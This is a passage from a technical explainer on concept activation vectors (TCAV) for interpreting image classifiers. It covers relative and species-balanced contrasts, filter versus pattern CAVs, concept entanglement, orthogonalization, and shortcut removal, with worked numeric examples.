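An analyst studying regularity can use pictures of irregular vessels as the negatives for regular ones. In the notation above, the difference is then 2f, and the part that all vessels share cancels. Kim and colleagues proposed such relative CAVs when they introduced the method. The analyst trains the classifier on two concept sets, such as brown hair and black hair, and the resulting vector measures which of the two an activation is closer to. With more than two concepts, the negatives for each are the pictures of all the others. For example, Kim and colleagues suggest dotted and meshed textures as the negatives for stripes.

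"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" uses relative CAVs in many of its experiments, including those on stripes in zebras and on the signs of diabetic eye disease. It also labels the chart with the "apron" result as relative. The zebra score therefore compares stripes with other textures, not with pictures in general, and this can change the sign of a result. The next table gives invented values for one zebra picture. The second column shows g · μ, the position of each texture's mean along the gradient. The value for random photographs is 1.

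| Texture | g · μ | Sensitivity with random photographs as negatives | Sensitivity with the other two textures as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 6 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Dotted | 4 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Meshed | 3 | 2 | −2 |

All three textures count towards zebra when the negatives are random photographs, but only stripes do when the negatives are the other textures. Both columns are correct, though an analyst who saw only the last one could report that dots count against zebras.

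The last column adds up to zero, as it always does when the CAVs are unscaled differences of means and the concept sets are of equal size. For every picture, at least one texture must therefore have a negative sensitivity (unless all three are zero), even if the network responds to all of them. With only two concepts, one CAV is the reverse of the other, so a score of 0.9 for the first means a score of 0.1 for the second, provided no sensitivity is zero. Relative scores can therefore show which concept favours the class more, but not whether both matter. Relative CAVs would also make the similarity check from the melanoma case useless, because the CAVs of two concepts contrasted with each other would always have a cosine similarity of −1.

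### Comparing birds of the same species

A relative CAV doesn't help when the concept is correlated with a particular class, as irregular vessels are with melanoma. In that case, the concept set and the negatives need to contain the classes in the same proportions. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) required this of its concept sets, with the same number of examples per class for each sub-concept. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this balance matters, using bird photographs.

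The researchers used CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird pictures labelled by species and attribute, and a ResNet-18 with a nonlinear classifier on top. Some species have a given attribute far more often than others, so pictures with and without it also show different mixes of species. The researchers computed each attribute's direction in two ways. The pooled contrast subtracts the mean of all pictures without the attribute from the mean of all pictures with it. The species-balanced contrast takes this difference within each species, then averages the differences, giving each species equal weight.

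An invented case shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a yellow breast adds c to a picture's activation, and the species adds s_A or s_B. There are 100 pictures of each species. A yellow breast is visible in 90 pictures of species A and 10 of species B. Then

pooled contrast = (c + 0.9 s_A + 0.1 s_B) − (0.1 s_A + 0.9 s_B) = c + 0.8 (s_A − s_B)

If s_A − s_B is three times as long as c and at right angles to it, the pooled contrast has a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with c, an angle of 67 degrees, because most of it lies along s_A − s_B. Within species A, the difference is (s_A + c) − s_A = c, and it is the same within species B, so the species-balanced contrast is exactly c.

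Schnoor and colleagues compared the share of pictures with positive sensitivity along each of the two directions, for ten attributes and ten species. These shares are in effect two TCAV scores for the same attribute and species. The researchers report that the two scores "can differ considerably" and plot every pair, but they don't summarise the gap in a single number.

Collecting more pictures did not close it. The researchers trained CAVs without balancing the species, using 40, 160 or 400 pictures, and repeated each setting 250 times. Scores varied less from one repetition to the next as the samples grew. Yet for some smoothed versions of the TCAV score, which count a sensitivity near zero as about half a vote, the error measured against the species-balanced score rose slightly. That error has two parts:

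mean squared error = variance + (average score − species-balanced score)²

More pictures reduce the variance, but the vector still converges to the pooled contrast. The gap between a smoothed score and the species-balanced score can even grow, because the smoothed score stays close to 0.5 while the vector is noisy and moves away from 0.5 as the noise falls. If the species-balanced score is 0.3 and the pooled score is 0.8, a small sample might give 0.6, while a large one would give 0.8, which is further from 0.3.

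Balancing by species also has drawbacks. In the invented case, the balanced contrast depends heavily on the 10 pictures of species A without a yellow breast and the 10 of species B with one. If activations vary equally within all the groups, its variance is about 2.8 times that of the pooled contrast. A species whose pictures all show the attribute contributes nothing to the balanced contrast. The exceptions may also be unusual in other ways. In many species the duller birds are females or juveniles, so a difference within the species can reflect sex or age as well as colour. Schnoor and colleagues caution that agreement with a reference direction does not by itself show that a CAV captures the causal effect of changing the attribute.

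### Choosing and reporting the negatives

No negative set is neutral, so the choice should follow from the comparison the analyst wants to make.

| Negative set | Comparison | Suitable when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | The concept with a typical input from that source | The concept is rare and the question is broad | Many negatives contain the concept if it is common |
| Inputs labelled as lacking the concept | The concept with its absence | The concept is common and the labels are good | Variants of one concept get similar vectors |
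| An opposing concept | One concept with its rival | The question is which of two variants the class favours | The score can't show whether both matter |
| Matched inputs | Similar inputs with and without the concept | The concept tends to come with a class or a source | Matches are scarce, and other differences remain |

The edited image pairs from the previous section match positive and negative examples most closely, because both show the same scene. Averaging within species matches them less closely, but it works with ordinary photographs.

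An author who publishes a score should name both sides of the comparison, as in "striped rather than dotted or meshed". Readers also need to know where the negatives came from, how many there were and whether several concepts shared them. If the negatives are random, checking 50 of them by eye gives a rough estimate of how many contain the concept. Counting the classes in each set would reveal an imbalance like the one in the bird pictures.

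It also helps to repeat the analysis with a second kind of negative set and publish both scores. The two scores may disagree and both be right, because each compares the concept with a different set of negatives. Even if they agree, the analyst should try new concept pictures.

For the melanoma classifier, a better-matched test would compare irregular with regular vessels among melanomas, do the same among harmless lesions, and average the two differences. This requires enough pictures in all four groups. With 70 pictures per concept, it may be hard to find enough melanomas with regular vessels, which are probably uncommon.

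## Classifier weights and the true concept direction

Most analysts turn the activations from both sets of examples into a single vector by training a linear classifier and using its weights. The classifier is trained to separate the two sets, but the direction that does this best can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. TCAV requires the second direction, because analysts interpret its score as the effect of adding a little more of the concept.

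### Large weights on empty channels

Brain researchers met this problem before CAVs existed. They often train a linear classifier to distinguish two mental states from many channels of data, such as electrodes on the scalp or small volumes of tissue in a scanner. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses examples with only two channels to explain why a map of the classifier's weights may not show where in the brain the two states differ, even though it seems to.

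Suppose channel 1 records a brain signal s mixed with a strong heartbeat d, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal, so the ideal weights are (1, −1). Channel 2 contains none of the signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as channel 1's because it is needed to cancel the heartbeat.

The empty channel can even get the larger weight. In a second example, the two states have mean recordings of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Its output correlates at 0.92 with the mental state, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place and miss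 the right one.

They distinguish backward models, which compute the signal from the data, from forward models, which describe how the signal produces the data. Only a forward model's parameters show where the signal is. They also show that a linear backward model can be converted into a forward model by multiplying its weights by the data's covariance matrix, which lists how much each channel varies and how each pair of channels varies together. In the second example, this turns the weights (1, 2) into a multiple of (1, 0), which is correct.

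### Two regressions in opposite directions

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this argument to CAVs. They call a CAV made from classifier weights a filter and propose a pattern CAV in its place. Let aᵢ be the activation of example i, and let its label tᵢ be +1 if the example shows the concept and −1 if it doesn't. With ridge regression as the classifier, the two methods solve these problems:

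- **Filter CAV:** choose h and b to minimise Σᵢ (tᵢ − h · aᵢ − b)² + λ|h|²
- **Pattern CAV:** choose h and b to minimise Σᵢ |aᵢ − tᵢh − b|²

The filter predicts the label from the activation, with a penalty λ on large weights. The pattern predicts the activation from the label. This second problem splits into a separate small regression for each number in the activation, so one number can't serve to cancel noise in another. Its solution is

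h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

For yes/no labels, this vector points along the difference between the two sets' mean activations.

Pahde and colleagues call everything in the activations that is unrelated to the label a distractor, whether it is random noise or another concept. Suppose the concept shifts the mean activation by c, and the distractors have the same covariance matrix C in both sets. With plenty of examples and no penalty, the two directions are

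filter ∝ C⁻¹c and pattern ∝ c

Multiplying by the inverse matrix C⁻¹ shrinks components along directions in which activations vary a lot and stretches those along directions in which they vary little, as a good classifier should. The filter points in the same direction as the pattern if the distractors vary equally in all directions, or if the concept lies along one of the principal axes of their variation.

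### A verdict that reverses

A small example, similar to one of Pahde and colleagues' toy experiments, shows how much this can matter. The concept shifts activations by c = (1, 0). The distractors have a variance of 0.1 in every direction, plus a variance of 1 along the diagonal (0.707, −0.707). Their covariance matrix has 0.6 in both diagonal entries and −0.5 in the other two, which gives

C⁻¹c ∝ (0.6, 0.5)

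The filter is about 40 degrees away from the true direction, (1, 0). It separates the two groups better than the true direction does because it is nearly at right angles to the noisy diagonal. Along (1, 0), the group means are 1 apart and the variance is 0.6. Along the filter, the means are only 0.77 apart, but the variance drops to 0.11. If the noise is Gaussian and the groups are of equal size, accuracy rises from 74% to 88%. The difference of means gives (1, 0), apart from sampling error.

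Now let the class output have the gradient (1, −2) for every input. The sensitivities, before scaling the vectors to length one, are

true direction: 1 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 1

filter: 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.4

Adding the concept raises the output, but an analyst using the filter, which is the better classifier, would get a TCAV score of 0 and wrongly report that the concept lowers the output.

### Rescaling the activations

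The filter can also differ from the concept direction when the distractors are uncorrelated, if some entries of the activation are on a larger scale than others. Pahde and colleagues prove that multiplying one entry by γ divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by γ. The same scaling multiplies both the matching entry of the pattern CAV and the concept's own shift in that entry by γ.

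Suppose a concept raises two activations equally and the noise is the same in both, so the filter and the pattern both point along (1, 1). If the first activation is then multiplied by ten, the concept's shift and the pattern both become (10, 1). The filter becomes (0.1, 1), 79 degrees from the pattern, even though the classifier's predictions don't change.

The network's predictions need not change either. Suppose the logit is 2a₁ − a₂, which gives a sensitivity of 1 along (1, 1). If a₁ becomes ten times larger, the next layer can compensate with a weight ten times smaller, and the gradient becomes (0.2, −1). The pattern's sensitivity is still 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, but the filter's becomes 0.2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.98. The filter's sensitivity can therefore have opposite signs in two networks that compute the same function, just because one layer's activations are scaled differently.

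Analysts can reduce this problem by putting all the numbers on a common scale before training the classifier, a step that Pahde and colleagues say people often overlook. They tried centring the activations, dividing them by their maximum, and doing both. Scaling brought the filters closer to the true direction, but the pattern CAV was still closer. This fits the previous example, where the error comes from the correlation between the two numbers. They already have equal variance, so rescaling them would leave the filter 40 degrees off.

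### Timestamps, bright bones and artificial birds

Measuring how far filters are from the true direction in real networks requires knowing that direction. Pahde and colleagues therefore prepared three datasets in which they controlled the concept, and trained three image networks (VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0) on each.

| Dataset | Task | Controlled concept |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, 25,331 skin images | Eight diagnoses | A timestamp printed on 1% of melanoma images |
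| Pediatric Bone Age, 12,611 hand X-rays | Five age groups | Extra brightness in 20% of the images from one age group |
| FunnyBirds, 6,000 synthetic birds | Ten invented classes | One part that defines the class, such as a red wing of a certain shape |

For the first two, they could produce the same image with and without the concept. For the birds, they swapped the part that defines the class for a random alternative and left the rest unchanged. The resulting change in activation, a(x⁺) − a(x⁻), is the true concept direction for that image. They then averaged the cosine similarity between each CAV and these directions over the images.

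In VGG16, the pattern CAV was closer to the true directions than a support vector machine's filter at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets. The filter had a higher AUC for separating images with the concept from images without it, so an analyst who chose by AUC would have picked the less accurate direction. Pahde and colleagues also examined the neurons with the largest entries in each timestamp vector. The pattern CAV's neurons responded to the timestamp, while several of the filter's responded to unrelated features.

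This comparison somewhat favours the pattern CAV, which is a difference of averages, because the true direction is also a difference between activations. But such a difference is the right standard for TCAV. If adding a timestamp moves the activation by a(x⁺) − a(x⁻), the gradient's dot product with that vector is the natural first estimate of how the output will change. Pahde and colleagues recommend the filter for tasks that only require detecting a concept. One example is a concept bottleneck model, which scores an input on a list of concepts and then predicts from those scores.

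### What happens to the TCAV score

In FunnyBirds, every part except the one that defines the class is random, so a network that classifies the birds correctly must be using that part. That part's TCAV score should then be far from the neutral 0.5. Pahde and colleagues averaged this distance over the ten classes, using activations from the last convolutional layer. Pattern CAVs reached the maximum distance of 0.5 in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Filters from four kinds of linear classifier did not consistently reach it.

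Maps of concept sensitivity across each picture suggest why. Pattern CAVs produced positive values mainly on the relevant part of the bird. The filters also produced scattered values elsewhere, and in VGG16 these outweighed the wing's own contribution for some wing pictures and made the total negative.

All the CAVs got a perfect result in ResNet18, probably because only average pooling and one linear layer follow the network's last block. Aslam and colleagues proved that the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1 in this case, so even a random vector would be 0.5 away from neutral. The measure also ignores the sign, so a score of 0 counts as perfect even for a part that the network relies on. The results for the other two networks are more informative, but they too would be more convincing if the measure required a score near 1.

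A two-dimensional experiment tested the opposite case, a concept that the model doesn't use. The model's weights were (1, −1) and the concept's direction was (1, 1), so the true sensitivity was zero. As the researchers rotated the distractor, the sensitivity measured with the pattern stayed at zero, while the sensitivity measured with the filter varied with the angle. They conclude that filters "may produce arbitrary TCAV scores".

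A pattern CAV doesn't fully solve this problem, though. The researchers plotted the sensitivity, not the TCAV score. With a finite number of examples, a pattern CAV will be slightly off the perpendicular, and in a linear model even a tiny sensitivity gives a score of 0 or 1. The score would be near 0.5 only when averaged over many samples.

### Removing a shortcut

CAVs also have a more practical use, which is to stop a network from relying on a misleading cue. This makes for a stricter test of the vector, because the researcher can check whether the network's behaviour has improved. Pahde and colleagues used a method called Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC). It continues training the network with an extra penalty,

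(∇h(a(x)) · v)²

which is zero when the output no longer responds to a step along the CAV v.

In the example with the noisy diagonal, a network could avoid this penalty and keep the shortcut. If v is the filter (0.6, 0.5), the dot product of v with a gradient of (0.5, −0.6) is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, but the sensitivity along the true direction (1, 0) is still 0.5.

After this extra training, the researchers tested each network on clean images and on images that all contained the misleading cue. VGG16 had the following accuracies.

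| Vector in the penalty | Bone age, clean | Bone age, all brightened | Skin, clean | Skin, all with timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 78% | 50% | 82% | 28% |
| Lasso filter | 77% | 55% | 82% | 30% |
| Logistic regression filter | 72% | 63% | 82% | 37% |
| Ridge filter | 71% | 61% | 82% | 31% |
| Support vector machine filter | 69% | 70% | 81% | 36% |
| Pattern CAV | 78% | 75% | 80% | 69% |

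(Lasso is a form of regression that sets many of the weights to zero.) On the skin images, the filters barely helped, while the pattern CAV raised accuracy from 28% to 69% but lowered it by two points on clean images. The researchers also measured how much the network relied on the timestamp, using an attribution method that divides the network's output among the pixels. The timestamp's share fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern CAV, but only to between 54% and 60% with the filters.

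Results were less uniform in the other two networks. In ResNet18, the pattern CAV was again the best for timestamps, at 73% against 60% for the best filter, but accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%. For the brightened X-rays, logistic regression did better than the pattern CAV, at 74% against 67%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may be correlated with brightness in this case. In EfficientNet-B0, the pattern CAV reached 61% on both kinds of altered image, while no filter exceeded 50% on the X-rays or 55% on the skin images.

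The advantage was also smaller for a cue that occurs naturally. Some ISIC2019 images show band-aids, which the researchers pasted onto test images. VGG16's accuracy on the altered images was 75% without the penalty, 76–78% with the filters and 79% with the pattern CAV. ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 already depended little on band-aids, so there was not much to correct.

### Why different estimators often agree

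Wenkmann and Garreau seem to contradict these findings. They computed CAVs with logistic regression, support vector machines and differences of means, and report that the vectors are "very similar across methods". Algebra from Schnoor and colleagues helps explain how both results can be right.

Some methods differ only in name. FastCAV takes the mean activation of the concept set, m₊, and subtracts the mean of all the examples together. If a share p of the examples belongs to the concept set, and m₋ is the mean of the negatives, the result is

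m₊ − [p m₊ + (1 − p) m₋] = (1 − p)(m₊ − m₋)

The factor is the half mentioned earlier when the two sets are the same size, and a different value otherwise. The direction is the same in either case, so FastCAV and the pattern CAV are always identical after scaling to unit length.

Ridge regression lies between the filter and the pattern, depending on its penalty. In the notation used earlier, and with λ measured per example, its direction is

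w ∝ (C + λI)⁻¹c

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty has the same effect on the direction as extra noise of variance λ in every direction. Once λ is much larger than the variances in C, the matrix is almost λI, which is why a strong penalty gives nearly the difference of means. The next table applies the formula to the example with c = (1, 0) and the gradient (1, −2), with all vectors scaled to length one.

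| Penalty λ | Angle from the true direction | Classifier accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40° | 88% | −0.51 |
| 1 | 17° | 80% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 3° | 75% | 0.90 |
| Pattern CAV | 0° | 74% | 1.00 |

The sensitivity changes sign at λ = 0.4. An analyst who tuned the penalty for the highest accuracy, as people normally do with classifiers, would choose the smallest value and get the wrong sign.

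A penalty's effective strength depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all the activations by ten multiplies their variances by a hundred, which makes the same λ a hundred times weaker relative to them. A software package's default λ can therefore produce something close to a pattern CAV in one layer and a filter in the next.

Small samples can also make the estimators give similar vectors. With a few dozen examples and thousands of numbers per activation, a classifier has too little data to learn how the distractors vary. If that variation is spread over many dimensions, the examples are all about equally far apart, and a support vector machine tends to give them similar weights, so its vector is close to the difference of means. With more data, the vectors may differ. For example, with Gaussian noise and no penalty, logistic regression converges to C⁻¹c rather than c.

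Wenkmann and Garreau trained their CAVs on 10 to 300 random examples and mainly analyzed logistic regression with a penalty. Under these conditions, different estimators could plausibly produce similar vectors. Pahde and colleagues studied cues that were small or faint relative to the rest of the image, where distractors have more influence. The two teams also measured different things. Wenkmann and Garreau compared the estimators with one another and note that, without a known correct answer, they can't determine which works best in later use. They still recommend the difference of means because it is quick to compute and varies little between random samples.

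Computing both vectors and publishing both TCAV scores takes little effort in a particular study. Cosine similarity alone isn't enough, because two CAVs with a similarity of 0.96 gave scores of 0.8 and 0.4 in the example with five zebras.

### What a difference of means absorbs

The pattern CAV is insensitive only to distractors that are unrelated to the label. If the concept pictures differ from the negatives in some way besides the concept, that difference stays in the vector, as in the earlier algebra.

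The filter can then be the better choice. In the example with the noisy diagonal, if the concept pictures also have a different background that shifts their mean activation by 2 along (0.707, −0.707), the difference of means becomes (2.41, −1.41), about 30 degrees from the true direction. The filter, which gives little weight to noisy directions, is about 26 degrees off on the other side. For a model with the gradient (1, 2), the sensitivity is 1 along the true direction and positive along the filter, but −0.41 along the difference of means, so the pattern CAV gives the wrong sign.

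*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) makes the same point about shortcuts. A shortcut is by definition correlated with the class, so a difference of means over all images mixes the shortcut with the features the network should use. Delzer and Bender therefore take both sets of examples from a single class, which removes the differences between classes but not any correlation within the class.

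Their study is also an independent test of pattern CAVs. It uses a method called Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), which changes the activations and not the training penalty. For each input, it replaces the part of the activation that lies along the CAV with the average value for images without the shortcut:

a_new = a − v(v · a) + v(v · z)

Here v has length one and z is the mean activation of those images. If v is 40 degrees off the true concept direction, as in the first example, 64% of the concept's shift remains in the activation.

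Delzer and Bender applied the method to ResNet-18 networks trained on five datasets that contained very few examples breaking the link between shortcut and class. In most of the datasets, each rare group had only eight training images. They found that pattern CAVs did better than CAVs from support vector machines "most of the time", but they don't give a count.

One of their experiments used 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The network should distinguish early follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, but it can use size as a shortcut because growing follicles are usually larger. The researchers measured accuracy separately for small and large follicles of each type and averaged the four values. The average was 72.5% for the uncorrected network, 76.6% after correction with a support vector machine's vector, and 81.1% after correction with a pattern CAV under otherwise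 identical settings.

The size of this gap is uncertain because the test set contained only about a tenth of the images and some of the four groups were small. The researchers had also selected the support vector machine's version because it did best on the validation images, and they learned only from the test set that the pattern CAV was more accurate.

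## Concepts that occur together

A CAV picks up whatever separates the two sets of examples, and often that includes a second concept. In photographs of celebrities, for instance, neckties and beards often appear together because both are mostly found on men, so a CAV for "necktie" may also respond to beards. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. By their definition, a CAV v for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

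a⁺ · v > a⁻ · v

for every activation a⁺ from an image that shows the second concept and every activation a⁻ from an image that doesn't. The "necktie" vector would then also work as a beard detector. A single exception breaks this condition, so in practice the researchers compare the two distributions of dot products, or the cosine similarity of the two CAVs.

### Where the overlap comes from

A "necktie" CAV may partly encode beards because most of the necktie pictures in the probe dataset show bearded men. The overlap may also come from the training data. If few training images showed a necktie without a beard, the network may not have learned to distinguish the two, and it may represent both along one direction whatever pictures the analyst chooses later. When concepts exclude each other, as red and blue do, the CAV for one tends to point away from the other.

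Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, estimated how much overlap comes from labels that occur together. They took photographs of objects, computed their activations with an image-text model and a small trained network on top of it, and had a language model label every photograph for 256 concepts. When they computed each concept's direction as a difference of means, the directions had a typical (root-mean-square) cosine similarity of 0.171 with one another. They then estimated all the directions jointly, using a ridge regression that predicts the activation from all the labels at once:

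activation ≈ b₀ + y₁b₁ + y₂b₂ + … + y₂₅₆b₂₅₆

Here y₁ is 1 if the photograph shows concept 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and b₁ is the shift associated with concept 1 when the other labels stay the same. The typical similarity fell to 0.111. Random directions in this 256-dimensional space would give about 0.063, so the labels account for roughly half of the excess over chance. The rest probably comes from the activations themselves or from concepts missing from the list.

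### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues use Elements, a dataset of synthetic images of coloured shapes in which they control which concepts occur together. Each image shows four objects, and in the simple version each object has one of three colours, four shapes and three textures. The network is trained to detect which combinations are present, such as "striped triangles". They trained a network on each of three versions of the dataset, which differ only in how red is associated with triangles.

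| Version | Rule | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every combination is equally likely | No positive association |
| 2 | Only triangles can be red | Small and positive |
| 3 | Only triangles can be red, and all triangles are red | Nearly as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

Dot products showed the same pattern. In version 1, the "red" CAV's dot products were about as high for images of triangles as for random images. In versions 2 and 3, they were higher for triangles.

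It is tempting to conclude that the networks came to represent red and triangle together, but the probe datasets changed too. The concept images for "red" contain four red objects that follow the rules of their version, so in version 2 they show nothing but red triangles. Suppose that all three networks kept colours and shapes on separate directions at right angles, and that every permitted pair of colour and shape was equally common in the random images. Differences of means would then have cosine similarities of 0 in version 1, 0.82 in version 2 and 1 in version 3. The examples alone could produce the whole rise. (The measured value in version 2 was small, perhaps because the researchers trained classifiers, which can partly discount shape when many random images also contain triangles.)

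Giving the version 1 network a concept set of only red triangles would isolate the effect of the examples. Giving the version 2 network red squares and circles would isolate the effect of training, although that network has never seen such objects.

### Whether the network used red

For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangle scored high across several layers in version 1. In version 2, red misleadingly did too. As evidence that the network probably didn't use red, Nicolson and colleagues report that it identified all 2,374 images with a striped triangle in a test set of 5,000.

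The perfect record does show that the network doesn't need red, since many of the striped triangles were green or blue. But it doesn't show that red has no effect. Suppose the logit were

10 × (a striped triangle is present) + 2 × (a striped red object is present) − 5

The logit would be 5 for an image with a green striped triangle, 7 for one with a red striped triangle and −5 for one with neither. A positive logit means the network reports the class, so every answer is correct. In version 2, a striped red object is always a striped triangle, so the extra term cannot cause an error. Training may favour the term, because the usual loss functions reward confident correct answers. If the network did use the term, a high score for red would be correct.

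A better test would be to repaint the red striped triangles green and compare the logits. Testing a striped red square would be even more informative because it separates colour from shape. These tests take little time in Elements, which generates an image in about four milliseconds.

### How counting signs magnifies a small overlap

Even if the network ignores red entirely, a very small overlap is enough to give red the highest possible score. Let r and t be the true directions of red and triangle, at right angles and of length one. Suppose the logit depends only on t, so that its gradient is t for every input, and suppose the "red" CAV is slightly contaminated:

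v = r + 0.05t

Then S(x) = t · (r + 0.05t) = 0.05 for every input (scaling v to length one hardly changes this). All the sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score for red is 1, the same as for triangle. Captum's magnitude score is also 1, because no sensitivity is negative. Only the raw sensitivities differ, at 0.05 for red and 1 for triangle.

The effect is weaker if the gradient varies between inputs. Let the gradient be t + nr, where n is noise with a mean of zero, so that the sensitivity is about n + 0.05. If n is normally distributed, 84% of the sensitivities are positive when its standard deviation is 0.05, but only 54% are when it is 0.5. The effect is therefore strongest in late layers, where gradients vary least.

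Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, produced such a false score in a trained network. Each image showed a single bar, and the network had to classify it as horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, and the researchers varied how often each colour went with each orientation. They measured the true effect of colour by changing every bar's colour and averaging the change in the network's output.

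| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The last two columns use different scales, so a gap between them is not necessarily an error. But a TCAV score of 1 accompanies no effect in one network and a large effect in another. When the researchers pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, TCAV scores ranged from 0.72 to 1, while the true effects ranged from 0.13 to 0.69.

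Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably caused the false score. If they took their colour examples from the same biased images, the calculation for the yellow-breasted birds applies here too. With a 90/10 split, the "red" vector would then contain 0.8 times the difference between horizontal and vertical bars. In that case, better-chosen examples might have prevented the false score.

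### Similarity matrices and balanced examples

Nicolson and colleagues recommend tabulating the cosine similarity of every pair of CAVs and checking the results against expectations. In an ImageNet network, the concepts closest to "field" were grass and earth, as expected. The table takes almost no computation and can reveal strong entanglement. It would miss the contamination in the last example, because a similarity of 0.05 is about what two random directions have in a layer of 512 numbers. The similarities also depend on the negative set, as the examples with shared negatives showed.

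A more direct test is to apply a CAV to images that show only the other concept. If a "red" CAV responds more to green triangles than to other green shapes, it also partly encodes "triangle". This test works in version 2 of Elements but not in version 3, which has no green triangles.

Concepts that exclude each other should have some negative similarity, as the earlier calculation for red, green and blue showed. For K such concepts, the same calculation gives −1/(K − 1), so the similarity weakens from −0.5 for three colours to −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative values in a version of Elements with six colours, and they suspected that the number of concepts was the reason.

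This also affects the scores. If a class depends only on blue, red still gets a low score, because a step along the "red" CAV is partly a step away from blue. The score is correct in the sense that repainting a blue object red would lower the output, but the analyst can't tell from it whether red counts against the class or blue counts for it.

If the overlap comes from the probe dataset, the analyst can balance the examples, as in the species-balanced contrast for birds. For the concept "red", the concept set would contain red squares, circles and triangles, and the negative set would contain the same mix of shapes in other colours, so that shape doesn't distinguish the two sets. This requires examples of every combination, and ten yes/no concepts have 1,024 combinations. A joint regression like Zhou and Gerych's needs far fewer because it assumes that the concepts' effects are additive.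 Neither method corrects for unlabelled concepts or separates concepts that the network has merged.

### Making the vectors orthogonal

Another remedy is to change the CAVs after computing them. The simplest way is to subtract from one CAV its component along the other:

v_red′ = v_red − (v_red · v_tri) v_tri

Projecting v_tri out of the red CAV works if v_tri is exactly the triangle direction, but v_tri usually contains some red too. Let red be (1, 0) and triangle (0, 1), and suppose the red CAV is (0.8, 0.6) and v_tri is (0.6, 0.8). The projection leaves (0.224, −0.168), which becomes (0.8, −0.6) after scaling to length one. If the network uses only triangle, with the gradient (0, 1), red's sensitivity changes from 0.6 to −0.6 and its TCAV score from 1 to 0. Both scores are wrong because the network does not use red.

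The order also matters. If the analyst instead leaves the "red" CAV unchanged and removes it from the "triangle" CAV, red still gets a false score of 1.

A method that treats all the vectors alike avoids the choice of order. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, train all the CAVs together and add a penalty for any that are not at right angles:

loss = pattern CAV loss + α |CCᵀ − I|²

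C is a matrix with one CAV per row, so CCᵀ contains all the cosine similarities. I is the identity matrix, which CCᵀ would equal if every pair of CAVs were at right angles. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty, and the analyst can also give chosen pairs a larger penalty.

The researchers tested this on 40 attributes in CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and on synthetic birds in which they had linked each type of beak to one type of tail 70% of the time. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were at or near right angles to each other in both VGG16 and ResNet18. The average AUC for detecting the concepts fell only slightly, though it rose for some concepts and fell for others. Among the CelebA concepts in VGG16, it rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". With a very large α, the AUC fell sharply.

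They also tested the vectors by adding the "necktie" vector to the internal code of a model that generates faces. The ordinary vector added moustaches and glasses along with the necktie, while the orthogonal one added mainly the necktie. In a second test, they printed a timestamp on 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and made a white box appear more often on images with a timestamp. Removing the timestamp concept with an ordinary pattern CAV improved accuracy only slightly on images with timestamps and lowered it considerably on clean images. With the orthogonal CAV, the network did well on both.

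These results support using the method for steering and for removing shortcuts. The method is riskier for TCAV, because the penalty imposes right angles that need not exist in the network. For example, CelebA's "goatee" and "no beard" attributes exclude each other by definition, so accurate vectors for them should probably point in roughly opposite directions. Adjusting both vectors equally can also make an accurate one worse. If the "triangle" CAV is exactly (0, 1) and only the "red" CAV is contaminated, at (0.8, 0.6), the closest pair at right angles is about (0.95, 0.32) and (−0.32, 0.95). The "red" vector is better but still contaminated, and the "triangle" vector now contains some "not red". Version 2 of Elements has a similar asymmetry, since every red object is a triangle but most triangles aren't red. As with filter CAVs, the AUC may not reveal the damage.

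Zhou and Gerych found a similar limit when they tested whether the sum of ten concept directions could find the one photograph, out of 278, that showed all ten concepts. The right photograph was among the top five results 57.5% of the time with the jointly estimated directions. Replacing these with the closest set of directions at exact right angles to each other raised the figure to 65.7%. Retraining the small network to move the concepts apart raised it to 72.8%, even though some overlap remained. The improvement is useful for a search engine, but the retrained network's vectors don't explain the original network.

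### Dividing the credit among all concepts

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that the basic mistake is to analyse each concept separately. Their method divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the labelled concepts at once. It also assigns a share to the label that the network predicts, such as a diagnosis, as a proxy for any genuine signs of the disease that nobody has labelled.

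1. Record the activations for a set of labelled images, and put all the labels and activations on a common scale.
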